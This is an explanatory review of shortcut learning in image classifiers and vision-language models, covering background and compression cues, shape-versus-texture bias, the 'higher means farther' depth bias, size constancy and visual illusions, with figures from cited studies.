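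The result for rotation fits their explanation better. Most photographs show objects the right way up, so ignoring orientation does little to improve a network's performance, and using it may help. The researchers also searched for the transformation that made different images of one category most alike. For fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no right way up, it was rotation. The best transformation differed between categories, which suggests that a single set of augmentations cannot match the natural variation in all of them.

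### Large pretrained models

Much larger training sets have not made networks invariant to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the embeddings of photographs with those of rotated copies in four pretrained models. The models included CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. In all four, the similarity fell as the rotation angle increased, most steeply in DINOv2.

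*What DINO saw* (2026) measured how rotating and shifting photographs affects a task that relies on DINOv2's features. A linear readout used the features to mark which parts of a photograph belonged to which kind of object, and its score was the average overlap between the marked and true regions. It scored 0.762 on normal photographs. When the researchers rotated the photographs by 90 degrees, computed the features, and rotated the features back before applying the readout, the score fell to 0.456. It would have stayed the same if the features had simply turned with the image. Shifting the photographs, with the part that left one side reappearing on the other, hardly changed the score (0.760).

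Sensitivity to rotation is not necessarily a defect. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) points out that captions sometimes mention an object's orientation or the direction of view, so keeping that information can help a model like CLIP match images to captions.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) comes closer to a held-out category test. It examines whether CLIP can recognise categories in a style, such as sketches, in which it has seen only other categories. CLIP could do this only weakly, and training on some categories in the test style could make it worse at recognising the rest. It did much better when the categories it had seen in that style were not among those it was later asked about.

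If a model has seen sketches of dogs but never of cars, it may take the sketched style as a sign of a dog, which causes mistakes only when "dog" is one of the possible answers. Jang and colleagues found similar errors with faces. Style is a different kind of change from size, but the same confusion could arise with size for things people nearly always photograph at one scale, such as insects in close-up or buildings from across the street.

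## How shortcuts keep a gradient flat

A shortcut can keep a gradient over size flat in three ways. The cue may lie beside the object, the transformation may be more common in one category than in others, or the property that defines the category may correlate with another property in the data.

### A cue beside the object

If a network recognises cars by the road under them, shrinking only the car in a photograph leaves that cue unchanged. Enlarging the whole photograph enlarges the road too, but asphalt at twice the size still looks much like asphalt. The cue fails only when the car is large enough to cover most of the road.

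Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone. A change in the apparent size of the lungs would not affect the token.

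Ordinary photographs contain many cues of this kind. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 classifiers on ImageNet backgrounds with the object missing, and all of them chose the right label more often than the 0.1% expected from guessing. However, a classifier can exceed 0.1% and still be wrong almost every time, and a network that can use the background when there is no object may still ignore it when there is one.

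The cue can also be another object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of keyboards, which nearly always appear with monitors. If a network has learned to detect monitors, removing the keyboard from a picture hardly lowers the network's score for "keyboard". Frisbees usually appear with people, who are easier to detect because they take up more of the image. *SpurLens* (2025) searched automatically for such cues in models that combine images and language, and found several of the models highly susceptible, although newer ones may do better.

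### A transformation that is more common in one category

In GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images, the real photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, while the generated images are uncompressed. A detector can therefore do well by using traces of compression.

*Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tested whether detectors trained on GenImage do this. Compressing the generated images made the detectors much less accurate, even at a high quality setting of 95. That result alone could mean that compression destroyed the traces image generators leave. But compressing real photographs from another dataset made the detectors more accurate at recognising them as real, so the detectors had apparently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph.

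Such a shortcut can produce a flat gradient if the researcher reports only average accuracy. Suppose heavier compression raises accuracy on real photographs from 80% to 95% and lowers it on generated images from 90% to 75%. If the test contains equal numbers of both, overall accuracy stays at 85%.

*AEROBLADE* (2024) isolated the effect of file format on a detector that uses the difference between an image and its reconstruction. The researchers used only generated images and labelled half of them "real". When they saved every difference image in a lossless format, accuracy was about 50%, as expected by chance. When they saved the difference images of the "real" half as JPEGs, the detector classified that half as real.

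The dataset can distort a gradient even if no network has learned the shortcut. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors that need no training on real and generated images. One of them seemed to improve slightly under heavy compression, which makes little sense. When the researchers first compressed all the images in the same way, the improvement halved, from 0.022 to 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Images from a single generator accounted for almost all of the remaining improvement.

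Size can be a cue in the same way. Suppose 90% of the objects shorter than 30 pixels in a dataset are aeroplanes, because people photograph aeroplanes from far away. A network that cannot recognise such a small object by its shape can output "aeroplane" and be right 90% of the time. Some networks in the experiments by Jang and colleagues used rotation similarly, treating an upside-down face as a sign of a particular person.

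### Two properties that vary together

A cue can also be part of the object. An elephant's shape and wrinkled skin are both distinctive, so either is enough to identify it in most photographs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes an experiment that separated the two by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet had a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their architecture.

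Many textures look similar over a moderate range of sizes. A network that relies on texture could therefore have a fairly flat gradient over size without representing the object's shape. Replacing the background would not reveal this, because the texture stays with the object. The same problem arises when a network estimates a quantity, because it can use apparent size to judge distance, or the total area of a group of dots to judge their number.

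### Three networks with the same gradient

Suppose networks have to distinguish cars from boats, and the test images show equal numbers of each at many sizes. The background is either road or water, and it matches the label (road for cars, water for boats) in 95% of the training images. It matches in 95% of the images in the aligned test, 50% in the decorrelated test, where it gives no information about the label, and 5% in the conflict test, which reverses the training correlation.

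A "shape network" recognises the object's shape with 95% accuracy at every size. A "cue network" uses only the background. A "switching network" uses shape at the trained size, also with 95% accuracy, and the background at all other sizes.

| Network | Size | Aligned test | Decorrelated test | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Trained | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Shape | Other | 95% | 95% | 95% |
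| Cue | Trained | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Cue | Other | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Switching | Trained | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Switching | Other | 95% | 50% | 5% |

All three networks have the same flat gradient on the aligned test. The cue network's gradient is also flat on the other tests, but its accuracy there is 50% and 5%, which reveals the shortcut. The switching network's shortcut is harder to detect because its accuracy drops only when the size is new and the background is uninformative or misleading. A researcher who checked for shortcuts only at the trained size would measure 95% on every test and conclude that the network uses shape.

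Real networks may use the background for some pictures and shape for others. If a network goes by the background in a share w of the pictures at a new size, its accuracy there on the decorrelated test is

0.95(1 − w) + 0.5w

With w = 0.4, accuracy is 77%. On the aligned test it is still 95% for any w, because both cues are equally reliable there. If the background agreed with the label in only 85% of the aligned images, accuracy at the new size would fall to 91%, which a researcher might dismiss as a small loss from resizing.

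*Corner Cases* (2025) shows a picture that fits this pattern. An ImageNet classifier labelled a goldfish correctly when it was 112 pixels across, but labelled it a sea lion at 84 pixels. The classifier may have relied on the background once the fish was small. A single picture can't establish this, since the sea lion label may have come from the smaller fish itself.

Researchers can build aligned and decorrelated tests by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. The ImageNet-9 images used in *Inference Dynamics* (2026) show the same object, at the same size and position, on a background from its own category or a random category. But *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) notes that pasting can itself change a classifier's answer. That study excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers differed by more than 8 between 800 original photographs and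 800 check images.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images, and detecting roads may reduce those errors as much as detecting the shape of a car. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the rule the network learns depends on how easy each rule is to learn, which in turn depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method.

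Training minimises a loss function, which measures the network's error. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If roads alone raise p to 0.99 for every car, the loss on each car image is about 0.01. Learning the car's shape as well could reduce the loss by at most that amount, so training does little to make the network learn it. The usual optimisation methods also tend to find simple functions, and large training steps make the network more likely to learn simple patterns that many images share.

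More data rarely solves the problem by itself, because the proportion of car photographs that contain roads will be about the same in a set of a million as in a set of a thousand. The architecture can block some shortcuts. For example, convolution makes it harder for a network to use an object's position.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested how architecture affects shortcut learning. They added a 4 × 4 pixel white patch to the training images in four datasets, and the patch's position revealed the category. All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on images without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy and vision transformers the most, with perceptrons in between. Larger training steps and longer training increased reliance on the patch.

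This agrees with the point about convolution, but it applies only to shortcuts based on position. Convolutional networks might do no better with a shortcut based on texture. The clean test also removed the patch instead of moving it to random positions, so accuracy may have fallen partly because images without a patch were unfamiliar.

A shortcut based on size makes the gradient over size steep rather than flat, as with the pixel-counting rule for stars and moons. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on simple drawings in which several properties predicted the label equally well. The networks relied most on colour. Among the remaining cues, a 20-layer convolutional network relied most on size, followed by shape and orientation.

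### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. A large area of grass is more available than the outline of a small cow, even if the outline predicts the label better.

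To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden values, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. Both values follow bell curves of width 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other, where each feature has its own μ. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. With μ = 1.28 it is 90%, and with μ = 1.04 it is 85%. The network does not receive the two values directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

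x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions. The factors α_s and α_c control availability. Multiplying a feature by 64 makes it much more prominent in the input, but adds no information about the label.

The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated a shortcut bias by subtracting that classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's. Reliance is positive when a network's answers follow the shortcut more closely than the core feature, and negative when they follow the core feature more closely.

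When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and its availability (α_s) was 64 times that of the core feature (α_c), deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks had relatively little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

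A mathematical analysis gave a similar result. For very wide networks with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear unit (the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs), a more available shortcut has more influence than the core feature if

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c

With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.24 times as strong in the input for the bias to appear. The proof uses several approximations, including tightly clustered data, and gives only the direction of the bias, which could be tiny close to this threshold.

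Hermann and colleagues next used apparent size to control availability. They drew a circle and a square at random positions in each image, and the colour of each helped to predict the label. When the circle had four times the area of the square, a ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive. Networks may rely so much on backgrounds partly because backgrounds usually take up more pixels than objects.

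They found the same with photographs from Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird was always 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell sharply on test images whose background contradicted the bird. The best possible classifier would have been far less affected. Training with larger birds, grey backgrounds or partly erased backgrounds raised accuracy on the contradictory images. Maps of the influential pixels also shifted from the background to the bird when the bird-size setting rose from 40% to 80%.

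Besides making small sizes familiar, training a network on small objects may therefore increase its reliance on backgrounds, which would make its gradient look flatter on an aligned test.

### Traces of cameras and file formats

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in pixels. In a large collection of internet photographs, those with captions about football tended to be taken with longer lenses than those of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens had different exposure times. A camera's settings can therefore help predict what a photograph shows.

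To test whether networks use these traces, the researchers randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then recompressed a chosen percentage of the training images with their category's setting and the rest with a random setting. At 100%, the setting alone would narrow the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45.

They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the correlation became stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed according to the same scheme. On the original test images, weak correlations made no noticeable difference, but stronger ones reduced accuracy. The network also encoded more information about other traces, including resizing and camera make, although only the JPEG settings had been linked to the categories. It had apparently learned to use low-level traces in general.

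The researchers also trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, selected so that camera settings and subjects were correlated to different degrees. They measured how much camera type interfered with finding a photograph of the same subject. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation showed the most interference and recognised subjects least well. This experiment is closer to ordinary training than the JPEG experiment because the photographs kept their original traces.

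Camera traces could mislead an engineer who tests a network by photographing cars at several distances. If she uses one camera throughout, its traces stay the same while the cars' apparent size changes. Resizing the pictures with software would be a different test because it leaves its own traces.

### When a shortcut leads to failure

A network can use a shortcut without making more errors. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out when it does and does not, using a classifier with only two inputs. Both inputs are +1 or −1, and so is the label. The input Z stands for the property the task is about, and S for the shortcut. The classifier computes

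w_Z Z + w_S S

and outputs the sign of the result.

If Z always matches the label, training still gives the shortcut S some weight, as long as S predicts the label better than chance. But w_Z stays larger than w_S, so the classifier always follows Z and makes no errors, even where S is misleading.

If Z is sometimes wrong, the classifier switches to the shortcut, S, once S matches the label more often than Z does in training. Whether this does any harm depends on how often S matches the label in the new data. In one of Li's simulations, Z matches the label in 77.5% of cases and S matches it in 90% of the training cases, so a classifier with enough training examples follows S. This is better than following Z on new data where S matches the label 85% of the time, but worse than guessing where S matches it only 35% of the time.

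Extending the case in which Z is always right shows how a switching network could arise. Suppose +1 means "car" and −1 means "boat", the weights are 3 for shape and 1 for background, and a car's shape signal falls from 1 at the trained size to 0.2 at half size. A car on water scores 3 − 1 = 2 at the trained size, so the answer is "car". At half size it scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the answer is "boat". On a road, the half-size car scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, which is correct. The background decides the answer once the shape signal is weak, even though the weights stay the same.

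Li's model is far simpler than an image classifier, and its simulations only check the mathematics. But the model does explain why evidence that a network has learned a shortcut is not by itself evidence that the network will fail.

### Removing shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the training data. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks could classify images by a simple cue or by symbols that took much longer to learn. They favoured the simple cue when both were equally reliable, but used the symbols as well when the researchers made the simple cue misleading in some training images.

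A network can learn a new shortcut when an old one is removed. In the experiments with simple drawings, size became the main cue once colour no longer predicted the label. Stojnić and colleagues, however, greatly reduced sensitivity to every kind of camera trace by blurring training images, altering their colours and turning some of them grey. Accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects also rose, from 26.4% to 30.0%. They made finished networks less sensitive too, usually without loss of accuracy, by adding one layer trained to hide JPEG settings. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces, probably because they depend on similar fine details in the pixels.

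Other methods leave the images unchanged and give more weight to those in which the shortcut fails, but the training set must contain such images. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, propose a penalty that does not require them. Their method compresses each image into a short list of numbers and calculates how strongly each number correlates with the label. During training, it adds the most noise to the numbers with the strongest correlations and penalises the classifier if its output changes. The method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than the intended features do.

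The experiment used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly by shape would score 75%. One test kept the training correlation between colour and label, and the other reversed it.

| Training images in which colour matches the label | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
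|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, same correlation | 74.4% | 73.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Standard training, reversed correlation | 73.8% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| Penalty, same correlation | 68.8% | 69.7% | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Penalty, reversed correlation | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

The penalty made accuracy almost independent of colour, even when colour matched the label in every training image. In that case, two reweighting methods scored 0% on the reversed test. The penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points when colour was uninformative and so offered no shortcut.

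Results on photographs were weaker. When the backgrounds in the Waterbirds training images always matched the birds, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background only from 23.9% to 31.0%, which is still below chance. The penalty may have failed to separate the bird from the background, which covers much of the image. Accuracy on the worst combination was 87.3% when the researchers used features from a pretrained network and included some training images whose backgrounds didn't match the birds. With the same features and images, standard training reached 72.6% and a reweighting method reached 86.7%, so the penalty had little advantage over reweighting.

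Accuracy on microscope slides of tissue from hospitals not included in training was 83.3% with the penalty and 81.6% without it. Results with the penalty varied by about 2 points between training runs, so the 1.7-point difference may be due to chance.

### When the cue is reliable

A cue that holds wherever people use the network is arguably legitimate evidence. Cars are more common on roads than on water, so a person who sees a blurred shape on a distant road can reasonably guess that it is a car. Penalising a network for using such a cue can make it less accurate. In the experiment with coloured digits, when colour matched the label 90% of the time in both training and testing, the penalty reduced accuracy from 83.2% to 72.1%. Sensitivity to camera traces can also be useful, since Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to them were better at detecting generated images.

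A network should sometimes use context, but networks often use it more than the evidence justifies. To test for this overuse, Hermann and colleagues compared their networks with the best possible classifier, and found that the networks relied on backgrounds more than the backgrounds' predictive value warranted. People also use context, but missing context harms their answers much less, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

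Relying on a cue does not make a network invariant to size, even if the cue is reasonable to use. If a classifier labels small cars correctly because of the road, its flat gradient is good evidence about how it handles small cars on roads, but no evidence about how it handles them on a ferry. Similarly, a hospital that wants to use a pneumonia detector trained elsewhere has to test it on its own scans, because a flat gradient measured on the original hospitals' scans could depend on those hospitals' tokens.

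## Apparent size and distance in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. They have to disregard apparent size when identifying an object but use it when judging how large or how far away the object is.

### Size constancy

Size constancy is perceiving an object as the same size while its image shrinks with distance. When a car drives from 20 m to 40 m away, its image on the retina halves in length, but people don't see the car itself shrink.

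Because apparent size depends on the ratio of real-world size to distance, size constancy requires information about distance. Any error in the estimated distance causes an error in the estimated size. Suppose a viewer thinks a 4 m car is 30 m away when it is 40 m away. If she works out its length from its image, she will get 3 m.

Size constancy therefore requires a model to combine apparent size with distance, rather than ignore apparent size. As the car drives away, its judged length should stay the same, because its apparent size and distance change together. If a toy car replaces it at the same distance, the judged length should fall. A model that outputs "about 4 m" for anything it labels a car would keep giving the same length as the car drives away, but would be wrong about the toy.

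### Guessing distance from a photograph

An ordinary photograph does not record distance, but an object's height in the image often gives it away. Suppose a camera with a focal length f of 1,000 pixels points horizontally from a height H of 1.5 m above flat ground. A point on the ground at distance Z then appears below the horizon by

h = fH/Z

If a level camera is 1.5 m above the ground and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the ground appears 150 pixels below the horizon at 10 m, 75 pixels at 20 m and 30 pixels at 50 m. Objects on the ground therefore appear higher in the picture the farther away they are. Objects above the camera appear lower as they get farther away. For example, a lamp on a ceiling 1 m above the camera appears 200 pixels above the horizon at 5 m and 100 pixels above it at 10 m.

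Apparent size is another cue to distance. Among objects of similar real size, the one that looks larger is nearer, but the cue can mislead when real sizes differ, because a lorry behind a bicycle can still look larger.

Both cues are valid in some scenes. Dividing the formula for apparent size, r = fR/Z, by the one for height, h = fH/Z, cancels distance and gives the object's real size, R = Hr/h. If the camera is 1.5 m above the ground, a car 100 pixels long whose wheels touch the ground 37.5 pixels below the horizon is 1.5 × 100 / 37.5 = 4 m long. The cues become shortcuts when a model applies them to scenes where they don't hold.

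### Photographs in which higher does not mean farther

In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models rely on the rule "higher means farther". They took questions about distance from two benchmarks, EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench-3D, and compared how high the two objects appeared in each image. They called a question consistent if the farther object was higher and counter if it was lower. The consistent questions therefore form an aligned test, and the counter questions form a conflict test. They set a question aside as ambiguous if the heights differed by less than 5% of the image.

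In EmbSpatial-Bench, 80.9% of the questions were consistent and only 10.7% were counter. In CV-Bench-3D, the shares were 60.5% and 10.8%. A model could therefore do well on either benchmark by using height alone.

The researchers tested three small open models, Molmo-7B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both as released and after fine-tuning on 80,000 to 2 million spatial reasoning examples. They also tested the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B and RoboRefer-2B, which shares NVILA's base model but was trained on more than 20 million examples, some with depth measurements.

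Every model was more accurate on the consistent questions. After fine-tuning on 2 million examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered 60.9% of the consistent questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and 24.0% of the counter ones. These questions have four options, so 24.0% is about chance. Even Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell from 73.3% on the consistent questions to 41.7% on the counter ones, although on CV-Bench-3D it fell only from 98.1% to 90.8%.

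This comparison can't establish that height causes the errors, because photographs in which the farther object is lower may also be harder for other reasons. For example, one object may partly hide the other, or their apparent sizes may be misleading.

### The SpatialTunnel scenes

To isolate height, Min and colleagues drew scenes of a square tunnel, 2 m wide and 2 m high, with the camera looking along its central axis. Each scene contains two objects at different fixed depths. Each object can appear in any of 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling, which gives 256 arrangements. They drew each arrangement 12 times with different colours, shapes, sizes and lighting, for a total of 3,072 images.

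The farther of two objects is higher in the image if both are on the floor, and lower if both are on the ceiling. Each object's distance from the camera is the same in both cases, so a model that judges depth should give the same answer.

For each image, the researchers asked four versions of a yes-or-no question about which object was closer or farther, balanced so that always answering "yes" would be right half the time. They scored each open model by the probability it gave to the correct answer, considering only "yes" and "no", so a score of 0.5 means the model favours neither answer.

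The released version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower. The second score is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model favoured the wrong answer. The farther object was always about 1.3 to 3 times the physical size of the nearer one, so apparent size may have misled some models too. But this size difference was present wherever the objects were in the tunnel, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between the two scores.

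Min and colleagues did not have these probabilities for the commercial models, so they also compared the models by their final answers:

| Model | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as released | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million examples | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.2, default | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 98.0% | 92.2% |
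| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90.5% | 93.3% |

GPT-5.2 became far more accurate with reasoning on, and its gap halved. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a slight gap in the opposite direction. The bias is therefore not inherent to vision-language models, and a small model with suitable training can largely avoid it in these simple scenes.

As with other gradients, the size of the gap depends on the measure. After 2 million examples, NVILA has a gap of 4.3 percentage points in its answers but 12.7 points in its probability scores. Height still affects the probability it assigns to the correct answer, even when its answer stays the same.

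### Trading the size of one object against the other

In another version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues varied the objects' sizes instead. They kept the depths fixed and made the two sizes add up to 0.4:

s₁ + s₂ = 0.4

s₁ is the size of the farther object and s₂ the size of the nearer one. They increased s₁ from 0.1 to 0.3 in ten equal steps, so s₂ fell from 0.3 to 0.1. At the start, the farther object looks much smaller than the nearer one, as one would expect. By the end it looks larger, so a model that uses apparent size to judge distance should choose the wrong object.

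They defined the size-bias gap as the score at the start minus the score at the end:

Δₛ = v(s₁ = 0.1) − v(s₁ = 0.3)

where v is the average probability given to the correct answer. A large positive gap means that the model relies on apparent size.

| Model | Mean score, all sizes | Score at s₁ = 0.1 | Score at s₁ = 0.3 | Size-bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as released | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
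| Molmo-7B, as released | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million examples | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million examples | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The fine-tuned versions of Molmo and NVILA relied on apparent size the most. Their scores stayed above 0.5 even when the size cue favoured the wrong object, so apparent size did not completely determine their answers. RoboRefer had a similar mean score but a much smaller gap.

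Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the flattest gradient, but its score is close to 0.5 at every size, which is what random guessing would produce. Its answers do not depend on apparent size, but they hardly depend on depth either, so the flat gradient is no evidence that the model can judge depth.

A model whose gradient over size is flat at 0.5 need not be answering at random. If it always picks the higher object as the farther one, and the farther object is higher in half of the images, it will be right half the time at every size. Qwen2.5-VL-3B may do something like this, given how strongly height affected it in the original tunnel.

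The mean score would not be enough on its own either, because a model that used only apparent size could score close to 1 at one end of the range and close to 0 at the other, and still average about 0.5. Good depth judgement requires both a high mean score and a small gap.

### Whether more training data increases the bias

*Why Far Looks Up* states in its abstract that the bias towards height "intensifies under data scaling", meaning it grows with the amount of training data. The results only partly support this. The table gives the height gaps on the two benchmarks and in the tunnel, and the size gaps in the other version of the tunnel, all in percentage points.

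| Model and extra training examples | Height, EmbSpatial-Bench | Height, CV-Bench-3D | Height, tunnel | Size, tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, none | 28.6 | 17.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Molmo-7B, 400,000 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 18.4 | 12.4 |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million | 25.8 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 24.6 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, none | 21.9 | 34.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 400,000 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 22.9 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million | 19.6 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 20.7 |
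| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, none | 22.1 | 20.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 400,000 | 25.5 | 7.3 | 17.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million | 36.9 | 8.2 | 29.5 | 1.8 |

On EmbSpatial-Bench, only Qwen had a larger height gap after 2 million examples than before fine-tuning. Molmo's gap grew on all three tests up to 400,000 examples, then returned to about its original level or slightly below. NVILA's gap on CV-Bench-3D almost disappeared. The evidence for a growing bias is stronger for apparent size, where fine-tuning on 2 million examples more than quadrupled the gap for both Molmo and NVILA.

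Some of the smaller changes may be noise. EmbSpatial-Bench has only 129 counter questions and CV-Bench-3D only 65, so accuracies on them have standard errors of about 4 and 6 points.

The accuracy gap between consistent and counter questions can shrink without the model improving. NVILA's gap on CV-Bench-3D shrank because its accuracy on counter questions rose from 40.0% to 93.8%. Qwen's shrank because its accuracy on consistent questions fell from 75.5% to 62.0%, while accuracy on counter questions stayed at about 55%.

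### Height and distance inside the models

Min and colleagues also looked for the bias in the models' internal activity. They asked each question twice, swapping the objects the second time. For example, they asked whether a cup is left or right of a plate, then whether the plate is left or right of the cup. Because the picture stays the same, subtracting one pattern of activity from the other leaves mainly the effect of the spatial relation. They averaged these differences over many pictures to find a direction in the model's activity for each of "above", "below", "far" and "close".

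They then measured how closely the directions for height and distance matched:

E = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If "above" has a cosine of 0.5 with "far" and −0.5 with "close", and "below" has the reverse, E is 0.5. If height and distance are unrelated, E is 0.

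E was positive for all the models, but it predicts accuracy poorly across models. RoboRefer had a lower E than NVILA after 2 million examples (0.36 against 0.55) and was more accurate on EmbSpatial-Bench's counter questions (59.7% against 41.1%). The released version of Molmo had the lowest E, 0.28, but answered only 34.9% of those questions correctly.

How consistently a model represented distance, measured by the similarity of the far–close differences across pictures, was a better predictor of accuracy on counter questions. Consistency in the tunnel scenes had a rank correlation with this accuracy of 0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench-3D. This fits the idea that a clear internal representation of distance protects a model from the height shortcut, but doesn't prove it, because the models also differed in size and training, and nobody altered the representation to see whether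 accuracy changed.

### Testing size constancy directly

A model could judge distance correctly and still misjudge size. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested size constancy along with colour and shape constancy. Colour constancy means seeing a white wall as white in different lighting, and shape constancy means seeing a round plate as round from the side. Their benchmark, ConstancyBench, has 253 image and video tasks, some adapted from classic psychology experiments and others based on everyday scenes.

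They gave the tasks to 33 models and seven college students. The students did better than the models in all three areas, although a few models, such as GPT-4V, came fairly close. The models did best on shape. Most were between 50% and 80% accurate on size. Larger models tended to do better on size, and the number of parameters accounted for about 34% of the variation in accuracy.

The comparison with people is of limited use because the method guaranteed a high human score. If fewer than 80% of the students answered a question correctly, the researchers rewrote it and gave it to new participants, which is a sensible way to remove confusing questions but also removes those that people find hard. Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest that people probably use one general mechanism for colour, size and shape, because the students' scores did not differ significantly between the three. The evidence for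 this is weak, since it comes from seven people with consistently high scores.

A correct answer about size doesn't necessarily show size constancy. Asked whether a near car and a distant car in a picture are the same size, a model that has learned that cars are usually about the same size can answer "yes" on that basis alone. To rule this out, the test needs matching pictures in which the distant car really is smaller.

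### Size illusions

Illusions can also be used to study how a system judges size. In the Ponzo illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length cross a pair of converging lines, and the upper one looks longer. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) note in *MindSet* that researchers often explain this illusion by how people infer depth. The converging lines look like railway tracks running into the distance, so the upper line seems farther away, and a farther object would have to be larger to take up the same space in the image. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it than when small ones do.

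A model that answers that the upper line looks longer might process size as people do, or it may just have recognised the picture, since textbooks and websites often print these figures with an explanation.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with six illusions, including Ebbinghaus and Ponzo. Half of their 396 images showed the original figures. They altered the other half to reverse the correct answer, for example by making the two central circles in the Ebbinghaus figure actually different in size. All five models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3, could name each illusion and give its textbook answer.

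The models answered 50.9% of all questions correctly, but only 23.7% of those about the altered images, which implies about 78% for the originals. A program that always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered images, while guessing would score about 50% on both. The models' scores were roughly midway between these two patterns. They gave the textbook answer about equally often whether or not it was correct, so their success on the originals was poor evidence that they had compared the circles.

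### Separating memory from poor eyesight

A model could also fail on an altered illusion because it can't see the difference. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* by making matched control images without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles in the Ebbinghaus figure. They used 27 illusions and 15 models, and asked about each image twice, once whether the two targets were the same and once whether they were different. A model got credit for an image only if both its replies were right.

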